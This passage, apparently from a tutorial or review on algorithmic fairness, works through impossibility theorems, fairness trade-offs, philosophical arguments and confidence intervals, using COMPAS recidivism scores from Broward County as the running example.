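This version of calibration is stricter than the one used so far, which only required people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so an analyst would have to replace each score with an observed reoffending rate before applying the theorem. The two balance conditions generalise equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

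Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions, but that score would not help a court tell defendants apart. If people with the same recorded facts must get the same score, deciding whether a more informative score can meet all three conditions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

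The proof starts from the fact that in a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Then:

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

Moving the terms in *y* to the right gives (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*), so if *y* is less than 1:

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so the left side is the same and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *y* = 1 and therefore *x* = 0. With the Broward base rates, if reoffenders of both races had an average score of 0.55, calibration would require an average of 0.48 for black defendants who did not reoffend and 0.29 for white defendants who did not.

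The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a neural network and to a judge's own probability estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk must give skewed estimates for at least one sex, give higher average scores to healthy people of one sex than the other, or give higher average scores to carriers of one sex than the other.

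*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can satisfy any two of statistical parity, error rate balance at every cut-off, and calibration in the looser sense. Statistical parity conflicts with error rate balance because, when groups have equal error rates, the shares of people flagged differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With unequal base rates, this product is zero only when the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate.

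Their main theorem is that if the two groups' data differ, a model that passes any finite list of tests of the kind they study will still fail some other test. This is less worrying than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the failed test may have no bearing on the decision.

#### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real data never satisfy an equation exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within *f*(ε) of each other or reoffenders in each group have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε), where:

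*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

For an error of 1%, *f* is 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by more than this (0.121), so reoffenders of both races would need an average score of about 0.9. If we replace COMPAS's two ratings with their observed reoffending rates, 0.61 and 0.31, reoffenders average only 0.50, so the scores cannot come within 1% on all three conditions.

For an error of 5%, however, *f* is 0.32, and the Broward base rates differ by less than that, so the approximate theorem rules nothing out. It shows that near-perfect fairness on all three conditions is impossible in Broward County, but leaves open whether moderate fairness is possible.

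#### Changing the assumptions

Other researchers have avoided the conflict by changing what has to be equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* summarises work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. They found the conditions under which both are possible. A given score still corresponds to the same risk in each group, but the decisions do not have equal predictive values when the base rates differ.

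*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, people respond to the rule that classifies them, and a designer can choose a rule under which error rate balance and predictive parity both hold. By Chouldechova's identity, such a rule must normally make the groups' base rates equal. The result is theoretical, and an analyst testing a tool on past records cannot change the base rates.

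### The total amount of unfairness

None of this gives the combined size of the violations when some are unavoidable. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that does, for any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that 70% of all the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, whatever their group:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

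*Imbalance* is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. *Miscalibration* is the difference between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. The weight on each difference is the share of all people who have that outcome or score, multiplied by the proportion of those people in one group and by the proportion in the other. The weight is therefore small if few people have that outcome or score, or if nearly all of them belong to one group.

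On the right, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if they reoffended and 0 otherwise. The difference in group prevalence is one group's share of reoffenders minus its share of non-reoffenders. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget".

They also give a version for yes-or-no classifiers, which we can check on ProPublica's counts for 6,150 black and white defendants. Of those rated higher risk, 61.9% reoffended, compared with 31.8% of those rated low risk. We use these rates as the two scores. All differences are the value for black defendants minus the value for white defendants.

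| Term | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among those who did not reoffend | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Imbalance among those who reoffended | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Miscalibration among those rated higher risk | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Miscalibration among those rated low risk | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants were 66.3% of reoffenders and 54.7% of non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference again gives 0.0263.

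Imbalance accounts for 56% of the total and miscalibration for 44%, a more even split than one might expect from the public dispute. The 21-point gap in false positive rates produces a gap of only 0.064 in average scores, because the two scores are 0.30 apart. The rating may matter more to a defendant than the probability behind it.

Positive imbalance means that black defendants had higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome, so the scores look too harsh on black defendants. Positive miscalibration means that black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same score, so the scores look too lenient on them. Removing the imbalance while keeping the same mean squared error would require increasing the miscalibration to 0.0263.

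Violations in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a score were too high on average for black defendants who did not reoffend and too low for those who did, the two weighted differences could add up to zero. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable, and they suggest that a regulator who objects to them could instead limit the largest violation, or the sum of the violations' absolute values, and use the identity as a constraint on what is possible.

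#### Experiments on four datasets

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the Broward data and on three other standard datasets: Adult (income by sex), German Credit (credit risk by age) and Bank Marketing (responses to a bank's marketing by age). They left the protected trait out of the models' inputs and calibrated each model's scores overall.

In the first experiment, they trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, starting with one input and gradually adding more. As the models' mean squared error fell, total unfairness also fell, staying close to the line that the identity predicts. A close fit was expected because the identity is a theorem, but it shows that sampling error and grouping the scores into 20 bins had little effect. As they added inputs, the total was divided differently among its terms, and individual terms sometimes changed sign.

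The second experiment, which is more relevant to practice, tested methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360, including ones that reweight the training data, constrain training or alter the finished predictions. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which increased the total. Similarly, when a penalty for imbalance was added to a logistic regression, increasing the penalty reduced imbalance but raised miscalibration and the total. On the Broward data, penalising imbalance only among reoffenders reversed the sign of the imbalance among non-reoffenders.

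Meeting a single fairness criterion often reduces accuracy, as the penalty experiment shows. Greater accuracy reduces the net total of unfairness, however, because a lower mean squared error leaves less unfairness to distribute. Giving every defendant the same score of 0.466, the overall base rate, would produce a mean squared error of 0.249. Compared with that, COMPAS's two ratings reduce the total by only 9%.

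A more accurate model can have a wider gap in false positive rates than the model it replaces, because the identity fixes only the sum. Mean squared error can also fall while the share of correct yes-or-no classifications stays the same.

The conflict depends partly on outcomes being yes-or-no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. People with the same outcome then get the same prediction whatever their group, and both groups have the same average outcome at each prediction. Calibration and balance both hold, although the predictions are crude and the groups' average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30.

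### What a small tolerance allows

Bell and colleagues argue that the impossibility results matter less in practice than many researchers assume, because practitioners seldom need exact equality. They asked how many combinations of rates become possible if the groups' rates may differ by a few percentage points.

For accuracy and the two error rates, the answer is a short formula. Let γ be the largest difference allowed on each measure and *d* the difference in base rates. The share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that are feasible is:

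4γ / *d* − 4γ² / *d*²

Exact equality requires a tool's two error rates to equal each other, but a tolerance of γ lets them differ by up to 2γ / *d*. With Broward's base rates, a tolerance of 1 percentage point makes 30% of error rate combinations feasible, and a tolerance of 5 points makes 97% feasible. Many auditors would accept a 5-point tolerance, which almost eliminates the conflict between equal accuracy and error rate balance.

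Replacing accuracy with positive predictive value makes the algebra harder, so Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the solutions with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. The counts depend on the rounding, but the increase is still informative. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and they were also more common at higher positive predictive values.

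They then looked for solutions in five real datasets on exams, school performance, loans, diabetes and the American census. For each outcome and protected trait, a program searched for a list of people to select that kept both error rates and the positive predictive value within tolerance, while 30% of those selected were errors. For 3 of the 32 combinations, no list of any length worked. One of these involved Ukrainian students' results in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns. The base rates for long commutes differed more between racial groups, but the criteria were easier to meet because those rates were closer to 50%.

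The program had the true outcomes when it chose the lists, so the experiment shows that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

Their three measures also omit the negative predictive value, so they can miss a large gap between groups. For example, using Broward's counts, a tool could leave white defendants' ratings unchanged and flag 899 of the 1,901 black defendants who reoffended and 510 of the 1,795 who did not. The false positive rates would be 28.4% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, the false negative rates 52.7% and 47.7%, and the positive predictive values 63.8% and 59.1%. Every gap is under 5 points, so the tool would pass. But accuracy for black defendants would drop from 63.8% to 59.1%, and among defendants rated low risk, 44% of black defendants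 would reoffend compared with 29% of white defendants, widening that gap from 6 points to 15.

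## Deciding which criterion should count

When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet every criterion, so whoever judges a tool has to decide which failures matter. Researchers disagree about this partly because they differ in how much they trust the outcome data and in what they mean by fair treatment.

### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the best-known case for holding everyone to the same standard of risk. A court that detains people before trial can make two mistakes. Let *F* be the harm of detaining someone who would not have committed a violent crime, and *M* the harm of releasing someone who would. For a person with risk *p*, detention has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and release has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Detention is the less harmful choice when:

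*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crime is four times as bad as a needless detention, the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. The formula does not include the person's group. If *F* and *M* are the same for everyone, a court with different cut-offs for each race will detain some people who are less dangerous than others it releases.

A court can follow this rule exactly and still have unequal error rates, even for groups with the same base rate. Suppose the cut-off is 30% and two groups of 1,000 people have these risks:

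| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People below the cut-off | 800 with a 10% risk | 800 with a 15% risk |
| People above the cut-off | 200 with a 60% risk | 200 with a 40% risk |
| Would commit a violent crime | 200 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The court detains 200 people from each group. Group B has more errors of both kinds because its members' risks are closer to the cut-off, where predictions are least certain.

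Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a court holds two groups to the same standard, researchers have to compare the people at the margin, meaning the least dangerous person the court detains from each group. An error rate is an average that includes people far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. Researchers have to infer a human judge's cut-off from such averages, but they can often look up an algorithm's.

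Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that if a court must equalize false positive rates, the safest way is to give each group its own risk cut-off. Suppose a rule detains five people with a 10% risk of violent crime and releases nine people in the same group with a 50% risk. On average, 4.5 of the five detained would have committed no violent crime. If the court detained the nine instead of the five, the same would be true of 4.5 of them, so the false positive rate would not change. But detention would prevent 4.5 violent crimes on average instead of 0.5. Swaps like this improve any rule that does not detain the riskiest people in each group first.

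"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how much separate cut-offs would reduce public safety, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County and its own model of violent recidivism. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The paper compares each fairness requirement with a single cut-off and averages the results over 100 random splits of the data.

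| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal shares detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single cut-off would have released the person. Detaining 30% of the 3,377 defendants would put about 1,010 people in jail. With equal false positive rates, about 140 of them would be jailed in place of someone more dangerous. The last column gives the relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, not a rise in percentage points.

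The single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't claim that public safety settles the matter, but they add a legal argument for the single cut-off. A rule that releases a black defendant and detains an equally risky white one would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to racial classifications.

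### What the cost estimates assume

These estimates count a violent crime only if it led to an arrest. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (*Indiana Law Journal*, 2025), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that such calculations treat the existing model's predictions as the best available baseline. If rearrest records exaggerate racial differences in risk, a fairness constraint may correct an error instead of adding one. They analysed the COMPAS data with causal inference, which estimates what would change if one factor were different. They report that the data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make it worse. They also conclude that fairness constraints do not always reduce predictive accuracy.

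How much difference this makes depends on the size of the recording bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a hypothetical example of separate cut-offs, in which a court detains black defendants at a 20% risk and white defendants at 10%. If a violent crime by a white defendant were half as likely to lead to an arrest as one by a black defendant, a white defendant with a recorded risk of 10% would be as dangerous as a black defendant with a recorded risk of 20%. The two cut-offs would then hold both groups to the same standard, and their apparent disadvantage would disappear. A single cut-off on recorded risk would hold black defendants to a stricter standard. If the recording gap were smaller, some of the disadvantage of separate cut-offs would remain.

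Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they used violent crime partly because arrests for it seem less prone to label bias. The Indiana study finds only that the tradeoff can disappear in some cases. Causal estimates rest on assumptions about which facts influence which others, and there is no record of Broward's undetected crimes to check them against. The 7% estimate therefore holds only if violent arrests reflect violent crime equally well for both races. If police miss more of white defendants' crimes, the true tradeoff is smaller.

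### Equal shares from every group

Requiring a court to detain equal shares of each group is an example of statistical parity. In the notation used earlier, it requires:

Pr(*S* > *c* | *R* = *b*) = Pr(*S* > *c* | *R* = *w*)

COMPAS is far from meeting statistical parity, since it rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk. The equation for statistical parity does not include the outcome *Y*, so an analyst can test it on the day a tool comes into use, and errors in the outcome records cannot distort the result.

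People defend statistical parity mainly for hiring and admissions, where a positive decision gives someone a job or a university place. An employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so its outcome data are incomplete. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that a university chooses a class as a whole and may depart from a single cut-off to bring together students with different backgrounds.

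American employers usually test for statistical parity with the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, although software developers often treat it as one. They also consider it a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. For example, an employer that hires four of five men and three of five women fails, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. If we treat a low COMPAS rating as being selected, the rates are 41% for black defendants and 65% for white defendants, a ratio of 0.63, which is well below 0.8.

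Few people defend statistical parity for recidivism scores, because even a perfect predictor would fail it when base rates differ. In ProPublica's table, a perfect predictor would flag 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. To equalise those shares, it would have to flag some people who will not reoffend or clear some who will. The best reply is that the table records arrests, and a perfect predictor of arrests may predict crime poorly. But this supports equal shares only if the true reoffending rates are nearly equal, which would need other evidence to show.

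### Beliefs and actions

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things. Predictive parity bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given rating, but fairness usually concerns how people act. The right action depends on both the evidence and the consequences of being wrong.

She gives the example of a paediatrician who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but the disease is fatal without early treatment. In another example, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable if Bill sues him, but acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake. In both cases, knowing the probability is not enough to decide what to do.

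Hellman also denies that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. If an exam measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's, we still need to know whether its errors give men better or worse marks than they deserve.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains why calibration matters for action too. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would in effect apply a lower risk cut-off to black defendants. This example weakens Hellman's division between belief and action, although she allows that the direction of a test's errors matters.

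Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it suggests how a tool trades one error against the other for each group. For COMPAS, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and 0.5 times for white defendants. She treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The tool may rely on biased data, or it may add to an earlier injustice. The ratio can also differ between groups because of infra-marginality, even when the court uses one cut-off for both.

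She expects greater accuracy to reduce the unfairness, and suggests letting algorithms use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for white people but not for black people. She argues that American law allows more of this than developers assume. Using race this way might not have helped much in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race to their model did not improve its ranking of defendants. But they had few facts about each person, and none about housing.

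### The case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In one example, a teacher grades two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both sections.

In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are wrong (2 of 10 in Section 1 and 4 of 20 in Section 2). These wrong Bs go to 10% of the A students in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% of those in Section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, an A student in Section 2 who got a B, complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in the other section. In his view, Filbert was unlucky but has no reason to wish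 he had been in Section 1, so he can't complain that he was treated unfairly as a member of Section 2.

Long's description of the grading as calibrated does not quite fit the numbers, because an A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% in Section 2. For As to be 90% reliable in both sections, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in Section 2, and 49% of the A students there would get a B. This would widen the gap between the sections that Long's argument needs, so the error does not damage the argument.

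A more serious difficulty is that two different teachers could produce these results. One grades every paper by the same standard, but the A papers in Section 2 happen to be closer to the borderline. The other knows that Section 2 is weaker and marks down doubtful papers there. Filbert has a good complaint only against the second teacher, who would have graded the same paper more generously in Section 1. We can't tell which teacher he had from the false positive rates or the reliability of the Bs. Long's argument shows that the gap does not prove unfair treatment, but the treatment may still have been unfair.

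Long's second argument concerns what the criterion would require in other settings. If officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate. To equalise the rates, officials would have to raise the cut-off for black defendants or lower it for white ones. Raising it would deny money to black defendants while white defendants with the same risk received it. Equalising false negative rates, a more natural criterion when the decision is a benefit, would also favour white defendants, because COMPAS missed 28% of black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders. Equal error rates seem attractive in the bail case partly because they would help the disadvantaged group there.

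Long suggests that part of the criterion's appeal comes from confusing prediction with a lottery. If 150 people were known to be safe to take on a trip with room for only 120, it would be fair to give each the same one-in-five chance of being left out. A judge cannot hold a lottery among harmless defendants because the judge does not know which defendants are harmless.

### Coins, rooms and people

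Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests 11 proposed criteria against a single imaginary case. Everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No better prediction is possible, and the predictor ignores the rooms. If each coin lands as often as its label implies, these results are possible:

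| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The two rooms have the same base rate, but the predictor meets only one of the 11 criteria, calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. He limits this claim to predictions and leaves open whether the decisions based on them are fair. He also allows that failing one of the ten may be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated predictor may be unfair for other reasons.

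#### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that most predictions are troubling in a way the coin case leaves out, because they judge an individual by how similar individuals behaved. We can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release one defendant to measure the risk of reoffending, so COMPAS relies on what similar defendants did. Many philosophers think it is wrong to judge a person this way unless a stronger reason outweighs the wrong. Such a prediction therefore needs a justification, such as the crimes it prevents, and part of the justification might be that its errors do not fall too heavily on one group. Equal error rates could then be necessary for fairness to people even though they are unnecessary for coins.

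Viganò and colleagues identify a gap in Hedden's argument, but they neither claim nor show that any particular criterion fills it. Hedden also has a second version of the case that partly answers them. In it, a real, well-calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults from other people's records, and the borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. If judging people by others' conduct is wrong, it wrongs the people in both rooms equally.

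Another reply, *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), challenges the special status of calibration by rejecting the common view that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for members of different groups. The difficulty is the reference class problem, an old one in probability theory. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the observed rate for a given score depends on which group we use. A COMPAS score of 7 corresponds to about the same rearrest rate for black and white defendants, but to a lower rate for women than for men, so it has no single meaning for a black woman.

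Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a lack of calibration and unequal error rates are each unfair in some cases but not in others. An example that supports one criterion in one setting therefore does not establish it as a general rule.

#### Groups with unjust histories

Hedden acknowledges that his rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the room does not affect how a coin lands. His example is also extraordinarily unlikely, because dividing those 40 coins between the rooms at random would produce the split in the table about once in 138 billion tries. One possible case is still enough to show that a criterion is unnecessary. But large gaps between large groups of real people do not come from random assignment, so we need to ask what caused them.

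Calibration, the one criterion that survived Hedden's test, can miss unfairness when the labels are inaccurate. Suppose we change the case so that every coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. An attendant in room A records every head, while the one in room B misses a third of them. Officials make the labels from these records, so the labeled rate of heads is 0.6 in room A and 0.4 in room B. The predictor now predicts heads for everyone in A and tails for everyone in B. It is perfectly calibrated against the records, but it treats people with identical coins differently because of their room. Long makes a similar point about COMPAS and arrest records.

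Suppose the labels are accurate, but someone deliberately gave room A most of the coins likely to land heads, and heads means jail. Hedden would say that the predictor is still fair but the way the coins were distributed was not. He compares this to a congestion charge, which burdens poor drivers most. It may be better to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes than to make the charge more complicated. He also accepts that there can be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm when no remedy outside the algorithm is feasible.

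As in the coin case, unequal error rates in Broward County do not by themselves prove that the score is unfair. But the coin case is not evidence that the score is fair, because its labels are assumed to be correct, and the Broward County labels may be wrong.

### Values behind the formulas

Jacobs and Wallach think this argument is partly about what fairness is, and not only about how to measure it. Social scientists distinguish an abstract quality, such as socioeconomic status, from the formula they use to measure it. People who agree on what the quality is can discuss which formula captures it best, but comparing formulas cannot resolve a disagreement about what fairness is. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of what courts owe defendants. Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements stated openly as disagreements about values, because the people whom a system affects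 most are often unable to follow them in mathematical form.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits such as race. Applying this principle here requires deciding what justifies detention. If detention is justified by what a person would actually do, then people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, which leads to equal false positive rates. If it is justified by the person's risk, as far as anyone can know it, then people with equal risk should be treated alike, which leads to calibration and a single cut-off. The first answer fits the way people think about punishment and innocence, but a judge can apply only the second to an individual defendant.

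An evaluator who thinks several criteria matter can also combine them. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that the overall value of a predictor should be a weighted sum of utilities, one for each measure of accuracy or fairness. A utility can level off once its measure is good enough. The theorem does not supply the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral argument, but people using the method must state what they are willing to give up. In the Broward estimates, choosing equal false positive rates over a single cut-off closes a gap of 18 percentage points in those rates but increases violent crime by about 7%.

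In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) favours changing the decision over choosing a formula for it. He objects that fairness criteria apply only to the moment of decision. A college that admits everyone by the same grades and test scores treats similar applicants alike, but it reproduces the inequality of the schools they came from. Green proposes reducing both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who are judged unfavourably. For bail, reducing the harm could mean that a higher-risk rating leads to support or supervision instead of jail. The false positive rates might stay as unequal as before, but a false positive would do the defendant much less harm.

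Supporters of a single cut-off can agree with much of this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest community supervision, social services for released defendants, and a higher cut-off that would detain fewer people of every race. The main difficulty is that a company that sells a risk score cannot reform schools or abolish bail, and a judge with a hearing tomorrow still has to decide whom to release. Green's proposal is most useful to legislators and court administrators, who decide what a rating leads to.

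### Questions to answer before choosing

An evaluator should first establish who each kind of error harms, and how the harm to defendants and their families compares with the harm to victims. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is 2.6 to 15 times as serious as a false alarm, which imply risk cut-offs between 28% and 6%. Even after Barenstein's correction, 24% of Broward defendants rated low-risk reoffended, so a court that applied the highest ratio to general recidivism would have reason to detain the average low-risk defendant. Such ratios are hard to defend for people who have not been convicted, and it matters whether anyone consulted defendants before setting them.

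The harm done by mistakes may also differ between groups. Long points out that pretrial detention may do more damage to black defendants and their communities, perhaps because each further detention does more harm where many people are already in jail. If a missed crime is four times as bad as needlessly detaining a white defendant, and needlessly detaining a black defendant is 1.5 times as bad as needlessly detaining a white one, the cut-offs should be 20% for white defendants and 27% for black defendants. The cut-offs would differ because of the harm of detention, not the base rates, although an American court might still reject the difference.

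The error rate to examine depends on whether the label brings a penalty or a benefit. At a bail hearing, a false positive can send a harmless person to jail. California's prisons say they use COMPAS to identify needs such as drug treatment, and in that use the people harmed most may be those whose needs the tool misses. An evaluator should test a score separately for each use, because an error that is harmful in one may be harmless in another.

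Finally, the evaluator has to judge how much to trust the outcome data. The case for calibration and a single cut-off is strongest if the records are about equally complete for every group. If they are not, label bias will distort both calibration and error rates, so switching from one to the other will not solve the problem. Statistical parity does not use outcome records, but anyone who relies on it needs a separate reason to expect equal shares.

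## Telling a real gap from chance

Two groups will almost always differ a little on any measure, even if a model works equally well for both, because each group contains a limited number of people and luck affects how many of them the model gets right. An analyst has to work out how much of a gap luck could explain before interpreting it.

### An interval round a gap

Let *a* and *b* be the same rate in two separate groups, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of people on whom the two rates are calculated. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

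(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₁ + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₂]

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap. If someone repeated the study many times with new people, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true gap.

The standard error of the accuracy gap in ProPublica's table is √(0.638 × 0.362/3,696 + 0.670 × 0.330/2,454), or 1.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.4 points either way. For the false positive rate, *n*₁ and *n*₂ include only defendants who did not reoffend, so they are 1,795 and 1,488.

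| Measure | Black minus white (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.2 | −5.6 to −0.7 |
| False positive rate | +21.4 | +18.2 to +24.5 |
| False negative rate | −19.7 | −23.5 to −16.0 |
| Rated higher risk, but did not reoffend | −3.8 | −7.7 to +0.03 |
| Rated low risk, but reoffended | +6.1 | +2.9 to +9.4 |

The gaps in the two error rates are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap among defendants rated higher risk, which Northpointe cited in its defence, is just small enough to be due to chance, but the interval also includes gaps of more than 7 points.

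Analysts sometimes check whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap, but this can give the wrong answer. The intervals for accuracy are 62.3% to 65.4% for black defendants and 65.1% to 68.9% for white defendants. These overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The formula also assumes that nobody is in both groups, so it does not apply directly to a group's accuracy minus overall accuracy. The analyst can instead calculate the gap and interval between the group and everyone else, then multiply the gap and both ends of the interval by everyone else's share of the population. For black defendants, this gives an accuracy gap of −1.5 points with an interval of −2.6 to −0.5.

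The interval accounts only for chance, not for label bias or mistakes in choosing the sample. Barenstein's correction to the follow-up period, which fixes a mistake of the second kind, raises the difference in accuracy to 6.5 points, outside the original interval.

### Detectable and large enough to matter

A gap is statistically detectable if its confidence interval excludes zero. Whether it matters depends on its size and the harm the errors cause. With 500,000 defendants of each race, a difference in accuracy of 0.2 points would be detectable, but few people would change a policy because of it.

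In *Equal Confusion Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) test for a gap and measure its size separately. They use a chi-squared test to check whether the four cells of the two-by-two table have the same proportions in every group, and then calculate Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. For black and white defendants in ProPublica's table, the chi-squared statistic is 358, far above the 11.3 needed for significance at the 1% level. Cramér's V is only 0.24. This is small by the usual rule of thumb, which is a poor guide here because false positive rates in the same table differ by 21 percentage points. The chi-squared test is very strict, because even a perfect predictor would fail it if base rates differed.

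Setting a tolerance in advance and comparing the interval with it is more informative. With a tolerance of 5 points, the gap in false positive rates is clearly too large. The difference in accuracy is detectable, but its interval runs from 0.7 to 5.6 points, so the true difference could be above or below the tolerance.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own software for approving medical treatment, compares intervals with a tolerance in this way. It also calculates the power of each comparison, the chance of detecting a gap as large as the tolerance if one exists. Where power is below 80%, the audit reports the result as inconclusive instead of reporting that there is no gap.

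In small groups, a real gap is hard to tell from chance. If a model is right for 65% of a group of 30 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 17 points either way. Even if the overall accuracy were known exactly, a test on this group would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap between the group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Raising that chance to 80% would take a little over 700 people.

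The simple formula is also unreliable for small groups. If a model is right for all 10 members of a group, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 10 correct results are enough to establish perfect accuracy. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for accuracy and error rates, gives 72% to 100%.

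### Why the largest gap is too large

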